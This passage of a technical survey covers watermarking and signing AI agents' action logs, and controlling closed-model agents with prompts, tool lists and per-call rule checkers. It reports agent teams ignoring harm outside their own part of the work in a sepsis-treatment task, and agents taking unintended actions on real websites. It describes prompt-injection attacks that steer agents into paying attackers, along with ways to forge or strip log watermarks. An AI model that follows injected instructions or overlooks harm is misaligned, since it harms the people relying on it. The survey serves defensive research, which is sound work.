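| 4 | Pay | Uses step 3's favourites | Uses "search" instead of "book" |
| 5 | Search | Uses step 4's favourites | Correct favourites |
| 6 | Book | Uses step 5's favourites | Correct favourites |
| 7 | Pay | Uses step 6's favourites | Correct favourites |

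After a gap in the log, the detector never realigns if it uses the step-number key, but it realigns one step later if it uses the other key. If the window has $w$ actions, one deletion can spoil at most $w+1$ of the detector's comparisons. A log of 100 actions with SeqWM's window of three allows 97 comparisons, and five deletions can spoil at most 20 of them.

With a longer window, each deletion damages more of the watermark, but a shorter window gives fewer distinct contexts. Three tools and a window of three allow only 27 contexts, so the watermark keeps favouring the same choices.

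### Calibration against wrong keys

Repeated favourites can cause false positives in an ordinary z-test, as they can when an owner pools Agent Guide's runs. Suppose an unmarked agent books after every search, and its logs contain 20 such pairs. If the owner's key favours one of three tools in each context, there is a one-in-three chance that it favours "book" after "search". If it does, all 20 pairs count as hits, compared with 6.7 expected, and the z-score is 6.3.

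An and colleagues avoid this by scoring the same log again with many random keys. If $M$ is the number of wrong keys and $R$ is how many of them score at least as high as the owner's key, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+R}{M+1}$$

In the example, about a third of the wrong keys also favour "book" after "search" and score 20 hits. The p-value is therefore about 0.33, which is no evidence of a watermark.

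If nobody used the owner's key to produce the log, that key is one more random key, so it has at most a 1 per cent chance of ranking in the top 1 per cent. This holds no matter how repetitive the agent is or what the reseller has deleted. The test needs no model calls, but with 1,000 wrong keys its p-value cannot fall below about 0.001.

The guaranteed false alarm rate is an average over keys, so a single key may exceed it by favouring habits that many unmarked agents share. Ji and colleagues tested 200 keys on two models, with 30 sets of logs per key, and found average false alarm rates of 0.70 and 0.62 per cent at a nominal rate of 1 per cent. As with AgentWM's marks, an owner can test a key on unrelated agents before using it.

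### The retest of Agent Guide and AgentMark

An and colleagues also retested SeqWM on the nine combinations of benchmarks and small open-weight models in which they mostly failed to detect Agent Guide and AgentMark. SeqWM's z-scores ranged from 2.5 to 11.4, with p-values of 0.01 or less.

Because that yes-or-no test did not suit AgentMark, Ji and colleagues used the released AgentMark code to try to decode identifiers from 30 sets of 20 ToolBench runs. They recovered a 16-bit identifier from 29 sets and a 64-bit identifier from 23. The other seven sets had too little capacity for 64 bits.

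An unusual setting may partly explain SeqWM's own scores. According to the appendix, the wrapper raises every option's probability to at least 0.2 before it applies the tilt. If a model gives three tools probabilities of 95, 4 and 1 per cent, this step alone changes them to about 70, 15 and 15 after rescaling. With 20 options, an action at 95 per cent would fall to about 20. The extra randomness gives the watermark more opportunity to influence the agent's choices, but it could seriously harm an agent that was rightly confident. An and colleagues state that SeqWM preserves the agent's usefulness, but their main experiments measure detection, not task success.

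The role of the eight channels is also unclear. A version with one channel stayed near chance at every strength tested. Yet the paper's approximation gives a z-score proportional to $\gamma/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ channels, so at equal strength one channel should have a z-score about 2.8 times as high as eight, though with more distortion. The two versions may have differed in something besides the number of channels.

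### Renamed tools

SeqWM usually still works when actions are missing from the logs, but it depends on the exact names of the actions that remain. Ji and colleagues tested a version with a one-action window on ToolBench logs from five open models. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it detected every unedited set of logs and 81 to 93 per cent of sets with 30 per cent of their steps missing. After a language model reworded the tools' names and descriptions, it detected only 5 to 17 per cent of sets.

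The alternative groups tools by meaning and treats all the tools in a group as the same action. This raised detection after renaming to between 49 and 66 per cent, but lowered detection on unedited logs to between 71 and 84 per cent. It also reduced the watermark's capacity by about half.

A simpler remedy, when the new names still make sense, is to translate them back before checking the log. For example, if a reseller always changes `book` to `reserve`, the owner can change it back. Ji and colleagues tried this with software that matches each new name to the most similar original tool. In a closely related scheme, detection returned to 97–100 per cent. Meaningless names, such as `tool_7`, would make the matching harder.

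### TRACE: two watermarks in one log

Gao and colleagues concluded in July 2026 that no single key can survive both deletion and rewriting, and gave TRACE two watermarks with separate keys. Deleting a record moves later records to new positions, which breaks a key that depends on position. Rewriting doesn't change positions, but it can change any word, so a key that depends on content may not survive it.

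One watermark is in the choice of action. The wrapper hashes a secret key with the actions recorded at the previous decision and uses the result to give each available action a number $r$ between 0 and 1. It picks the action with the highest value of $r^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the action's stated probability. Suppose book, search and pay have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and receive the numbers 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Their values are $0.6^2 = 0.36$, $0.7^{3.33} \approx 0.30$ and $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so the wrapper picks pay. Over random keys, it picks each action with exactly its stated probability, so this watermark is distribution-preserving.

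The other watermark is in the number of records after each decision. Normally there is one, an observation such as the airline's reply. The wrapper computes a coin toss from a second key, the task's identifier and the decision's position. On heads, it adds a record that repeats information the agent already has and involves no tool call. The log therefore has one or two records after each decision, in a pattern that only the key's holder can predict. An unmarked log matches this pattern at about half of its decisions, so the probability that an unmarked log with 30 decisions matches at all of them is about one in a billion.

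Both watermarks can be used with a closed model because the wrapper draws the action and writes the log. The verifier needs the keys, the log, the task identifier and the list of actions available at each decision, but not the stated probabilities.

### Why certain choices carry no signal

To test the choice of action, the verifier recomputes $r$ for the logged action and scores it as

$$\varphi = -\ln(1-r)$$

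An unmarked log has an average score of 1, because the key's numbers had no influence on its actions. In a marked log, actions with high numbers win more often. Gao and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi] \ge 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the choice, using natural logarithms. The two sides are equal only when the choice is certain. In that case the same action wins whatever number it receives, so its score averages 1, as in an unmarked log.

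For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the theorem guarantees an average of at least 1.51, and the exact average is 1.78. The owner then needs about 26 decisions for an expected z-score of 4. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the average is only 1.19, and the owner needs about 460 decisions.

The redundant records do not have this limitation, because the wrapper can add a record even when the agent had only one option. In their tests, however, Gao and colleagues counted only decisions with at least two options.

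### What TRACE survived

Gao and colleagues ran TRACE on GPT-5.4 mini through an API service, as a developer using a closed model would. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, agents with TRACE completed 83.6 per cent, unmarked agents 82.4 per cent and agents with a biased watermark 74.3 per cent. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, agents with TRACE completed 81.1 per cent and unmarked agents 81.3 per cent. On ToolBench, they completed 76.6 and 77.2 per cent respectively. TRACE added 11 or 12 redundant records to an average ALFWorld log.

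The next table gives z-scores on ToolBench after two kinds of edits. For the rewriting test, a language model replaced every recorded action with a different one that a reasonable agent might have taken.

| Watermark | Unedited | 70% of observations deleted | Every action rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased watermark | 7.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| AgentMark | 15.9 | 8.7 | −4.0 |
| TRACE, choice of action | 11.3 | 4.1 | −3.5 |
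| TRACE, number of records | 14.3 | Below 2 | 14.3 |

TRACE's score for choices becomes negative after rewriting because the substituted actions tend to have low numbers, which is why the original draw did not select them. The record counts stay the same because replacing an action does not add or remove a record.

Each of these z-scores comes from well over 100 pooled runs. A ToolBench task has only about 1.4 usable decisions, and each of TRACE's two watermarks identified about 8 per cent of single runs at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. When ten runs were pooled, the watermark in the record counts was always detected, and the one in the choices was detected 62 per cent of the time. ALFWorld tasks have 23 to 25 decisions, and detection from a single run succeeded in 85 to 94 per cent of cases.

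The deletion result is less impressive than it sounds because Gao and colleagues deleted observations and kept every decision, reasoning that the reseller cannot change what the agent did. A reseller who removed most of the decisions from a log before handing it over would do far more damage than the 70 per cent in the table.

A reseller who recognised the redundant records could also delete all of them without making the log less useful, because they contain nothing new. Random deletion does make it less useful, since it has to remove about half of all observations to hide the record counts. Deleting the redundant records would leave only the watermark in the choices, which is vulnerable to rewriting. Gao and colleagues expect an audit to catch such edits by comparing the log with the provider's own record of what ran, but they did not test one. An owner with that record could also compare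 it with the disputed log without needing a watermark.

### How an observer can forge a watermark

SeqWM's favourites return whenever the same actions recur, so it is open to the same kind of forgery as Agent Guide.

In October 2026, Rahaman and colleagues measured this risk while presenting their own watermark, AgentAnchor. A simulated attacker studied up to 200 marked ALFWorld logs, learned which actions the watermark seemed to favour in each context, and edited 50 unmarked logs to match. The table shows how many of the 50 passed as the owner's when the attacker had studied all 200 logs. The last column counts those in which the verifier also decoded the owner's identifier without knowing whom to test for.

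| What the key depends on | Passed | Identified as the owner's |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions, as in AgentMark | 17 | 8 |
| Recent actions, as in SeqWM | 9 | 4 |
| The meaning of recent observations | 41 | 21 |
| The meaning of recent observations and a new session identifier | 1 | 0 |

Rahaman and colleagues copied only the inputs to AgentMark's and SeqWM's keys and used AgentAnchor's embedding and test throughout, so these are not forgery rates for the original methods. The attacker was also well informed, because the logs it studied included marked versions of the tasks it later forged.

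### AgentAnchor's session key

AgentAnchor gives every run a new public identifier and includes it in the key for each step:

$$k_t = \text{HMAC}_{\kappa}(\text{session identifier},\ \text{types of the last three observations})$$

HMAC is a standard keyed hash, and κ is the owner's secret. An observer who learns the favourites from one session can't use them to predict those in another, because the new identifier changes every step key. The identifier need not be secret, but it must never be reused. When Rahaman and colleagues let the attacker forge logs for sessions it had already studied, 44 of 50 passed.

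Software sorts the observations into four types by meaning, so moderate rewording left 91 per cent of the step keys unchanged. At each usable step, the key splits the available actions into two halves and selects some bits of an eight-bit owner identifier. The wrapper makes the actions in one half more likely if the parity of those bits is 1, and those in the other half more likely if it is 0.

The verifier calculates how likely the logged actions would be under each of the 256 possible identifiers and picks the identifier with the highest likelihood, then repeats the calculation with wrong keys. This decoder tolerates errors, unlike AgentMark's linear equations. When Rahaman and colleagues corrupted 30 per cent of the marked steps, the decoder found the right identifier in 30 of 50 logs. Solving the equations directly gave the right identifier in 5 logs and a wrong one in 44.

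AgentAnchor changes the agent's behaviour considerably. At the steps that carry a mark, the total variation distance between the original and tilted probabilities averaged 0.38, so the watermark must change at least 38 in 100 of the agent's choices at those steps. Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that the agent performs as well with the watermark as without it.

The watermark is also easy to remove. With 30 per cent of steps missing, detection fell from 46 to 13 of 50 single ALFWorld runs, though pooling five runs still identified the owner in 8 of 10 groups. Renaming the actions, or deleting or replacing the session identifier, removed the watermark completely, even from pooled logs. Someone other than the log's holder, such as the marketplace where the session began, therefore has to record the identifier.

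In a scheme without session identifiers, Ji and colleagues forged logs by chaining pairs of consecutive actions from the owner's real logs. If the real logs contain "search, book" and "book, pay", the forger can write "search, book, pay", and each pair still carries its mark. Between 76 and 98 per cent of these forgeries passed, depending on the model. With session keys, a forger could no longer combine pairs from different sessions under one identifier. A complete copy of a single session would still pass, since its marks are genuine.

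### Stated probabilities in place of token probabilities

AgentAnchor needs more access than the other two methods. Its wrapper calculates how likely the model would be to write each available action and gives action $a$ the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\ell(a)/|a|}}{\sum_{b} e^{\ell(b)/|b|}}$$

Here $\ell(a)$ is the sum of the log probabilities of the action's tokens, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens. Including $|a|$ keeps the formula from penalising long names. Rahaman and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, on their own hardware. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra return no token probabilities.

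If an API still reports token probabilities when reasoning is off, a developer could label each option with a letter, ask the model for one letter and read the probability of each. This would work for up to 20 options if the API reports the 20 most likely tokens.

Stated probabilities are the other substitute. AgentAnchor's verifier reads the probabilities from the log, so verification doesn't depend on where they came from. Rahaman and colleagues don't claim that their formula matches the model's true choice probabilities. TRACE also shows that a wrapper can mark a closed model's choices using only stated probabilities, though these may not accurately reflect what the model would otherwise do.

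However, AgentAnchor's published results would not carry over to stated probabilities. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between a step's entropy under token probabilities and its entropy under stated ones. A step that can hold a lot of watermark data under token probabilities may therefore hold almost none under stated ones. Models also tend to write round numbers, which often produce ties, and AgentAnchor skips any step where the third and fourth most likely actions are nearly tied. If a model writes 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for example, AgentAnchor skips that step and embeds no data in it.

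Either way, the log has to include the probabilities, and the verifier has to trust them. A reseller could delete them, and Rahaman and colleagues found that slightly changing a few of them can erase the watermark. A developer with a closed model may find it easier to add a session identifier to SeqWM's or TRACE's key, because neither verifier needs logged probabilities. None of the three papers tests that combination.

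### Signed logs

A digital signature can protect a log without changing the agent's choices. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a wrapper that runs each tool call and signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it cannot forge a receipt for a call that did not happen.

If a reseller changes "book" to "search" in a signed record, the signature no longer matches. One record is enough to prove the change, whereas a watermark may need dozens of uncertain choices. The signature also works equally well when the agent had only one option. The developer can check it without probabilities or access to the model. Reading signed logs does not enable anyone to sign a new one.

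The receipts in that paper use HMAC, where the same key signs and checks, so anyone able to verify a receipt could also forge one. A public-key signature avoids this because the developer keeps the signing key and publishes a different key for checking. If each record is signed separately, a missing record still goes unnoticed. Including a hash of the previous record in each one reveals gaps in the middle of the log, but the reseller can still cut records off the end undetected.

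Signatures fail in the case that TRACE addresses, where a reseller wants to hide where a log came from. As Gao and colleagues point out, the reseller can remove all the signatures, and an unsigned log does not identify anyone. A watermark remains because it is in the sequence of actions. A signature also proves only who signed the log, so the travel company itself could sign a false one to deceive a customer.

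Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving a call should sign the receipt. After an agent books a flight, the airline would record what it received and returned, encrypt the record so that only the agent's owner could read it, sign it and publish it in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each receipt is 467 bytes. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28 milliseconds.

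Because the receipt is in a public log, a reseller could not remove it by editing its own records. But the airline encrypts the receipt for the owner named in the agent's access token. If the reseller issues that token and names itself as the owner, the travel company will not be able to read the receipts.

Figuera acknowledges other limits. The airline could collude with whoever runs the agent, the public log's operator could withhold some receipts from a search, and an action that involves no outside service leaves no receipt. The largest obstacle is that services have to take part, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

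The travel company can start signing its own logs immediately, using only its wrapper. If it were known to sign every log, the signatures would protect it against a marketplace that altered a log or invented one. It would need a watermark only for logs whose holder had a reason to strip the signatures, and the watermark would work only if the agent's choices were uncertain enough to carry it.

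## Controlling a closed model with prompts, permissions and checks on its actions

A signed log can prove that an agent made a bad purchase, but only after the money is spent. To prevent the purchase, a developer has to make the agent less likely to choose it or block it before it goes through.

Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent on a closed model. The agent reads emails and invoices, searches suppliers' catalogues and places orders. It may spend at most 500 euros per order and 2,000 euros per month. The company can no longer set sampling parameters or use prefill on the flagship models, but it still has six other controls. The table shows how each would affect an attempt to order a 900-euro chair.

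| Control | How the company could use it | Effect on the 900-euro order |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | State both limits at the start of the prompt | Makes it less likely |
| Instructions added during the run | Report how much of the budget remains | Makes it less likely |
| Tool list | Leave out `place_order` until a person approves a purchase | Stops all orders while the tool is missing |
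| Output format | Reject order forms with an amount above 500 euros | Stops it, but not two orders of 450 euros |
| Asking again | Have the model reconsider, or compare several answers | Makes it less likely |
| Rule on each tool call | Check the amount against both limits before ordering | Stops it |

### Prompts, tool lists and rules on the same tasks

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared several of these controls on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, an invoice might contain a line telling the agent to pay a different account. The paper paired 16 banking tasks with nine attacker goals and ran each pair twice on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model. The table gives percentages.

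| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 64.9 | 79.2 |
| Markers around outside text | 36.5 | 66.0 | 77.1 |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9 | 66.0 | 83.3 |
| Choosing a tool list for each task | 11.8 | 49.7 | 58.3 |
| NOMOS rules on each call | 0.0 | 67.4 | 70.8 |

With the two changes to the prompt, the agent completed as many tasks as before, or nearly as many, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded. NOMOS turns a written policy into rules and checks every proposed call against them. The injection still led the agent to try the attacker's call in 122 of 288 runs, but NOMOS blocked it every time. The 8-point drop in tasks completed without an attack could be due to chance, since there were only 16 tasks.

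### Instructions before and during a run

Most developers would start by writing the spending limits into the system prompt, but the model then has to apply them correctly at every step. Yu and colleagues also tested Gemma on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, with an airline's policy in the prompt. About 66 per cent of the calls that changed a record broke the policy, or 37 per cent under a more lenient reading of the rule on customer confirmation.

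Instructions can also assign responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of Claude agents made less safe choices than a single agent. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than 1,000 dollars per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least 1,445 dollars per patient. The agents therefore had to trade safety against cost.

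Either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team did the work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points or less. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed harm outside their own part of the work, they often ignored it or left it to someone else.

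The researchers then changed the team's instructions. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 points across the models. Having the manager write a safety specification raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32. Peer review did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the safety lead's benefit to the agents testing more, finding harm more often and trying more often to fix it. The specification had little effect on those behaviours and probably made the agents more cautious in general.

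A company that splits purchasing among several agents could likewise make one of them responsible for the whole budget. This would make overspending less likely, though that agent could still make mistakes. But the study tested only Claude models, and the gains varied among them. On a second task, building a news recommender, the combined instructions left a team of Opus 4.6 agents 8 points less safe than a single agent.

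The wrapper can also add instructions as circumstances change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepts new system messages during a conversation, with no special setting. Once the agent has spent 1,600 euros, the wrapper can add a message that 400 remain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can also take corrections while it is still working on a response.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising model that writes short notes to a search agent, such as a query to run next. Each note disappears after the agent's next action. Removing a note may count as editing the conversation's history, which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 both restrict, so developers using those models may have to leave old notes in place.

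### Training a model to give advice

A developer who cannot train the closed model can train a smaller one to advise it. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with small open-weight models in *How to Train Your Advisor*. For each task, the adviser writes several pieces of advice, and the wrapper adds each one to a separate request to the closed model. A program scores the resulting answers, and reinforcement learning makes the adviser more likely to write the kind of advice that led to high scores. Training needs nothing from the closed model except its answers.

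An adviser raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations from 67.2 to 85.6 per cent, although the test set had only 25 cases. The researchers had trained the adviser with the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini. Training with a frontier model on 200 examples would have taken about 32,000 calls. In a software task, another adviser cut Gemini 3 Pro's average number of steps from 31.7 to 26.3 without lowering the share of problems solved.

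Bad advice can reduce the larger model's accuracy. Before training, the tax adviser lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8 to 52.0 per cent. An adviser also needs to learn something the larger model doesn't already know. Asawa and colleagues found no significant gain from advising GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which it already did well.

For the purchasing agent, an adviser could learn which suppliers deliver late or which products staff tend to return. This might improve purchases, but the closed model could still ignore the advice, including advice about the budget.

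### Restricting tools and formats

If the company leaves `place_order` off the tool list, the agent can't use it to place an order. The wrapper should also refuse calls to tools not on the list, because the model may still write such a call. Opus 5 has an optional beta feature that lets developers add or remove tools between turns without losing the discount for cached input. Without it, developers who change the list pay to process the earlier conversation again.

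Tool lists work badly when an attacker wants to misuse a tool that the task requires. An agent that has to pay an invoice needs the payment tool, and a tool list does not control whom it pays. In the banking experiment, the lists also removed tools that the agent needed, which explains why it completed only 58.3 per cent of tasks when there was no attack.

Output formats restrict what the agent can put in a call. The wrapper can reject any order that doesn't list an approved supplier, a whole number of items and an amount no higher than 500 euros. The values can still be false, though. If the agent enters 480 euros for the 900-euro chair, the order will pass, so the wrapper should look up the price itself.

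### Asking again

Suppose the agent makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time. If its errors were independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer would reduce this to

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

or 2.8 per cent. But a model that has misunderstood the spending policy may make the same mistake all three times.

Even when answers vary, the wrapper may be unable to identify the right one. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran GPT-4o mini five times on each of 50 airline tasks. It completed 29.6 per cent of tasks on an average attempt, but only 8 per cent on all five. In 78 per cent of the failures, the final records were wrong although no tool had reported an error, so a wrapper that retried only after an error would have missed them.

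The wrapper could instead have another model approve or block each call, though that model can make mistakes. Yu and colleagues built a checker that read the whole dialogue before every change to the airline's records. Agents with this checker did about as well as agents with fixed rules, but their runs took 74 per cent longer. With a smaller model as the checker, they did worse. OpenAI's Agents API offers a similar automatic review, which developers must switch on.

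### Checking each call before it runs

A fixed rule takes the proposed call and the current records and returns "allow" or "reject". If $x$ is the amount of an order and $S$ is what the agent has already spent this month, the company's rule is

$$x \le 500 \quad \text{and} \quad S + x \le 2{,}000$$

If the agent has spent 1,300 euros and tries to place two orders of 450 euros each, the first passes and brings the total to 1,750. The second would bring it to 2,200, so the rule rejects it. The wrapper should calculate $S$ from its own records, because the model's account of its spending may be wrong.

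*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent calls `place_order` and the supplier is not on the approved list, the wrapper sends the decision to a person. Other responses include stopping the agent and running a different action.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested the language on a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out between 15 and 79 per cent of dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, but with rules it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result shows that rules can stop known dangers but is weaker evidence that they can stop unforeseen ones.

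Blocking a bad action can also help an agent finish its task. Reddy and colleagues added four checks to the airline agent, including one that refused cancellations the policy did not allow. When a check rejected a call, the agent received the reason and could try something else. Success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, though the researchers did not repeat that test. The checks added little in a retail simulation where the tools already refused forbidden actions.

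### Writing rules that work

In the airline study, one check was right all 161 times it rejected a call, while another was right only 5 per cent of the time, so a company has to test each check separately. It also has to decide whether a call should go ahead if the checking code crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call go ahead, which avoids blocking valid work, but blocking it is safer for a spending limit.

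Policies can be long, so Yu and colleagues had a language model draft the rules. The model turned the instruction to authenticate a user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two that perform authentication. Other draft rules referred to information that the tool did not receive. NOMOS uses ordinary code to find such errors and repair or reject the rules, and it kept only 10 of the 79 draft airline rules. With those ten rules, policy violations fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent of the calls that changed a record, and success on a single attempt rose from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent.

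### Rules made for one task

A spending limit allows any 300-euro payment within budget, including one that nobody requested. To prevent this, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write temporary rules for each request. If an employee asks for toner from a particular supplier, the rules might allow a catalogue search and an order from that supplier, and block everything else.

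The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more, but those proposals may reflect an attacker's instructions. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that can compare sets of logical conditions, to check whether each change would allow any action that the current rules don't. It applies stricter rules automatically and requires approval for looser ones. Only 6 per cent of changes needed approval.

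On all four groups of AgentDojo tasks, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Shi and colleagues approved every change automatically to simulate a careless user. With careful human review, no attacks succeeded. When Yu and colleagues reran the test on the banking tasks, 5.6 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79.2 to 62.5 per cent. Most of the successful attacks occurred in two tasks where the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account, so the temporary rules could not specify it.

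Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, address that problem with rules that depend on earlier steps. A rule could require the purchasing agent to read an approved order first, and then allow a payment only to the supplier and for the amount in that order. A model writes these rules from the user's request and the tools' documentation, without seeing emails or web pages that might contain an injection.

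The researchers tested Sapien with Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two Gemini models. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. Sapien blocked 93 to 95 per cent of AgentDojo attacks, compared with 83 to 87 per cent for tool lists. On a subset of Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks and more than 600 tools, it blocked 62 to 85 per cent, compared with 22 to 35 per cent for tool lists.

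Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an unrestricted agent, depending on the model. It also took longer, mainly because it had to write the rules. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that another model reads emails and other untrusted text but can't influence the program's sequence of actions. CaMeL also records where each value came from. If an invoice contains an attacker's account number, a rule can block the payment because the number came from an untrusted document.

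Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL lowered task success by 3 to 32 percentage points in its main evaluation, depending on the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes this loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will fall as models become better at planning and writing code. Because the loss varies so much between models, developers should probably measure it on their own model before adopting the design.

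### What good rules still allow

Under the NOMOS rules, the banking agent could pay anyone in the account's transaction history. In 8 of 288 runs, an injection led it to send money to one of these known recipients. The benchmark did not count this as a successful attack, because the money did not go to the attacker. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and involved $41,250. The purchasing agent could likewise buy unnecessary goods from an approved supplier without breaking any rule.

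More than 80 per cent of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on the meaning of a text, which ordinary code can't judge. A rule can check the price of a chair and who sells it, but it can't easily tell whether the chair suits the person who asked for it. Tiffany and colleagues use another model for some of these judgements and treat that model as compromised in their security tests.

A company can ask a person to approve unusual orders, but too many requests make reviewers careless. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) finds that human approval helps only after a fixed check has screened the actions, and recommends limiting the number of approval requests so an attacker can't tire the reviewer out. For example, the company might automatically reject orders over 500 euros and, of the rest, send a person only those from new suppliers.

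### What access to the model would add

A developer with full access can also change a model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In activation steering, the developer adds a vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at some layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

One way to find $v$ is to take the average activations for examples that show a trait and subtract the average for examples that don't. The developer can then adjust the trait gradually by changing α, which sets the strength.

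*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with prompting on three small open models. The targets ranged from a general aim, such as sounding enthusiastic, through a way of expressing it, to exact wording, such as using "hooray". Another model scored each answer on how well it matched the target, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The table shows the average combined scores for Gemma 2 9B on a scale from 0 to 4.

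| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Vector from average differences | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained on examples | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

On Gemma, steering matched prompting for general aims but fell behind as the targets became more specific. On the other two models, the prompt with examples did better than steering at every level of specificity. These tests measured writing style, so they do not show which method works best for controlling an agent's choice of actions. Newer steering methods may narrow the gap. Heyman and Vandeputte (*Steer Like the LLM*, 2026) trained a steering method to imitate the effect of prompts, and it compared favourably with prompting on two of three benchmarks.

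Steering may be more useful for adjusting how readily an agent acts. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) found a single direction in the activations that changes how often a model calls tools, with little effect on which tool it chooses. *RealControlBench* (2026) applies steering to the choice between calling a tool, asking for clarification and doing neither. The company could use steering to make its agent ask more often before ordering if the model were open, but with a closed model it would have to request this in the prompt.

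Training a model's weights can improve it more than giving it advice. Asawa and colleagues tested both methods on a small open model translating from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. An adviser raised the model's score from 31.2 to 39.0, while training the model directly raised it to 42.4. The adviser therefore achieved about 70 per cent of the gain from direct training.

Neither steering nor training guarantees that an agent will stay within a spending limit, so even a developer with full access to the model would need a rule in the wrapper. Anthropic, which has full access to Claude, responded to unintended actions on real websites in October 2026 by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

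### Where the wrapper cannot reach

The wrapper can check only the calls that pass through it, which excludes Anthropic's web search. The purchasing agent could put confidential budget figures into a search query, or read a page containing an injection, before the wrapper received any record of the search. The company can avoid this by providing its own search tool instead of Anthropic's.

OpenAI's Agents API includes a browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. The developer's application approves access to websites and handles sign-in. However, approving a shop's website does not approve each purchase there. If the agent can buy something by clicking a button, the wrapper may never receive a `place_order` call. The company could still enforce its limit outside the agent, for example with a payment card that declines charges above 500 euros.

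The same problem affects customers who add checks to an agent that someone else built. Progent can work as a proxy between such an agent and its external tools, but it can't protect tools built into the agent. The developer can cover those too by adding Progent to the agent's code.

Hidden reasoning limits what the wrapper can inspect and correct. Opus 5's reasoning summaries are off by default. If a developer turns them on, a summary might show that the agent chose a supplier because of a suspicious email, but the wrapper can't remove that conclusion because it has to return the reasoning blocks unedited.

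Anthropic's safety classifiers for Opus 5 can also refuse requests related to cybersecurity, which might happen if the purchasing agent compares software for testing a company's network. By default, the wrapper receives the refusal and its category. Developers can switch on a beta feature that sends refused requests to another model, chosen from their own list or by Anthropic. For cybersecurity refusals, that model can be Opus 4.8. Some of the agent's decisions would then come from a model that the company may not have tested with its prompts. A watermark that relies on stated probabilities would also use the other model's probabilities at those steps.

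In supported requests, OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra's agent work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. If the conversation stops after the agent has placed an order but before it has recorded the cost, the company's budget will be wrong. The wrapper should therefore record each order itself as soon as the supplier confirms it.

A carefully tuned prompt can also work less well when the model changes. Anthropic uses a fixed name for Opus 5, so developers choose when to move to it. Anthropic's migration guide tells them to remove old instructions to double-check work, because Opus 5 already does so and may check too much. It also recommends limiting the number of subagents (helper agents that the model starts), because Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. Some names do not always refer to the same model. OpenAI updated the model behind `chat-latest` in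 August, October and November 2026, and recommends other models for products.

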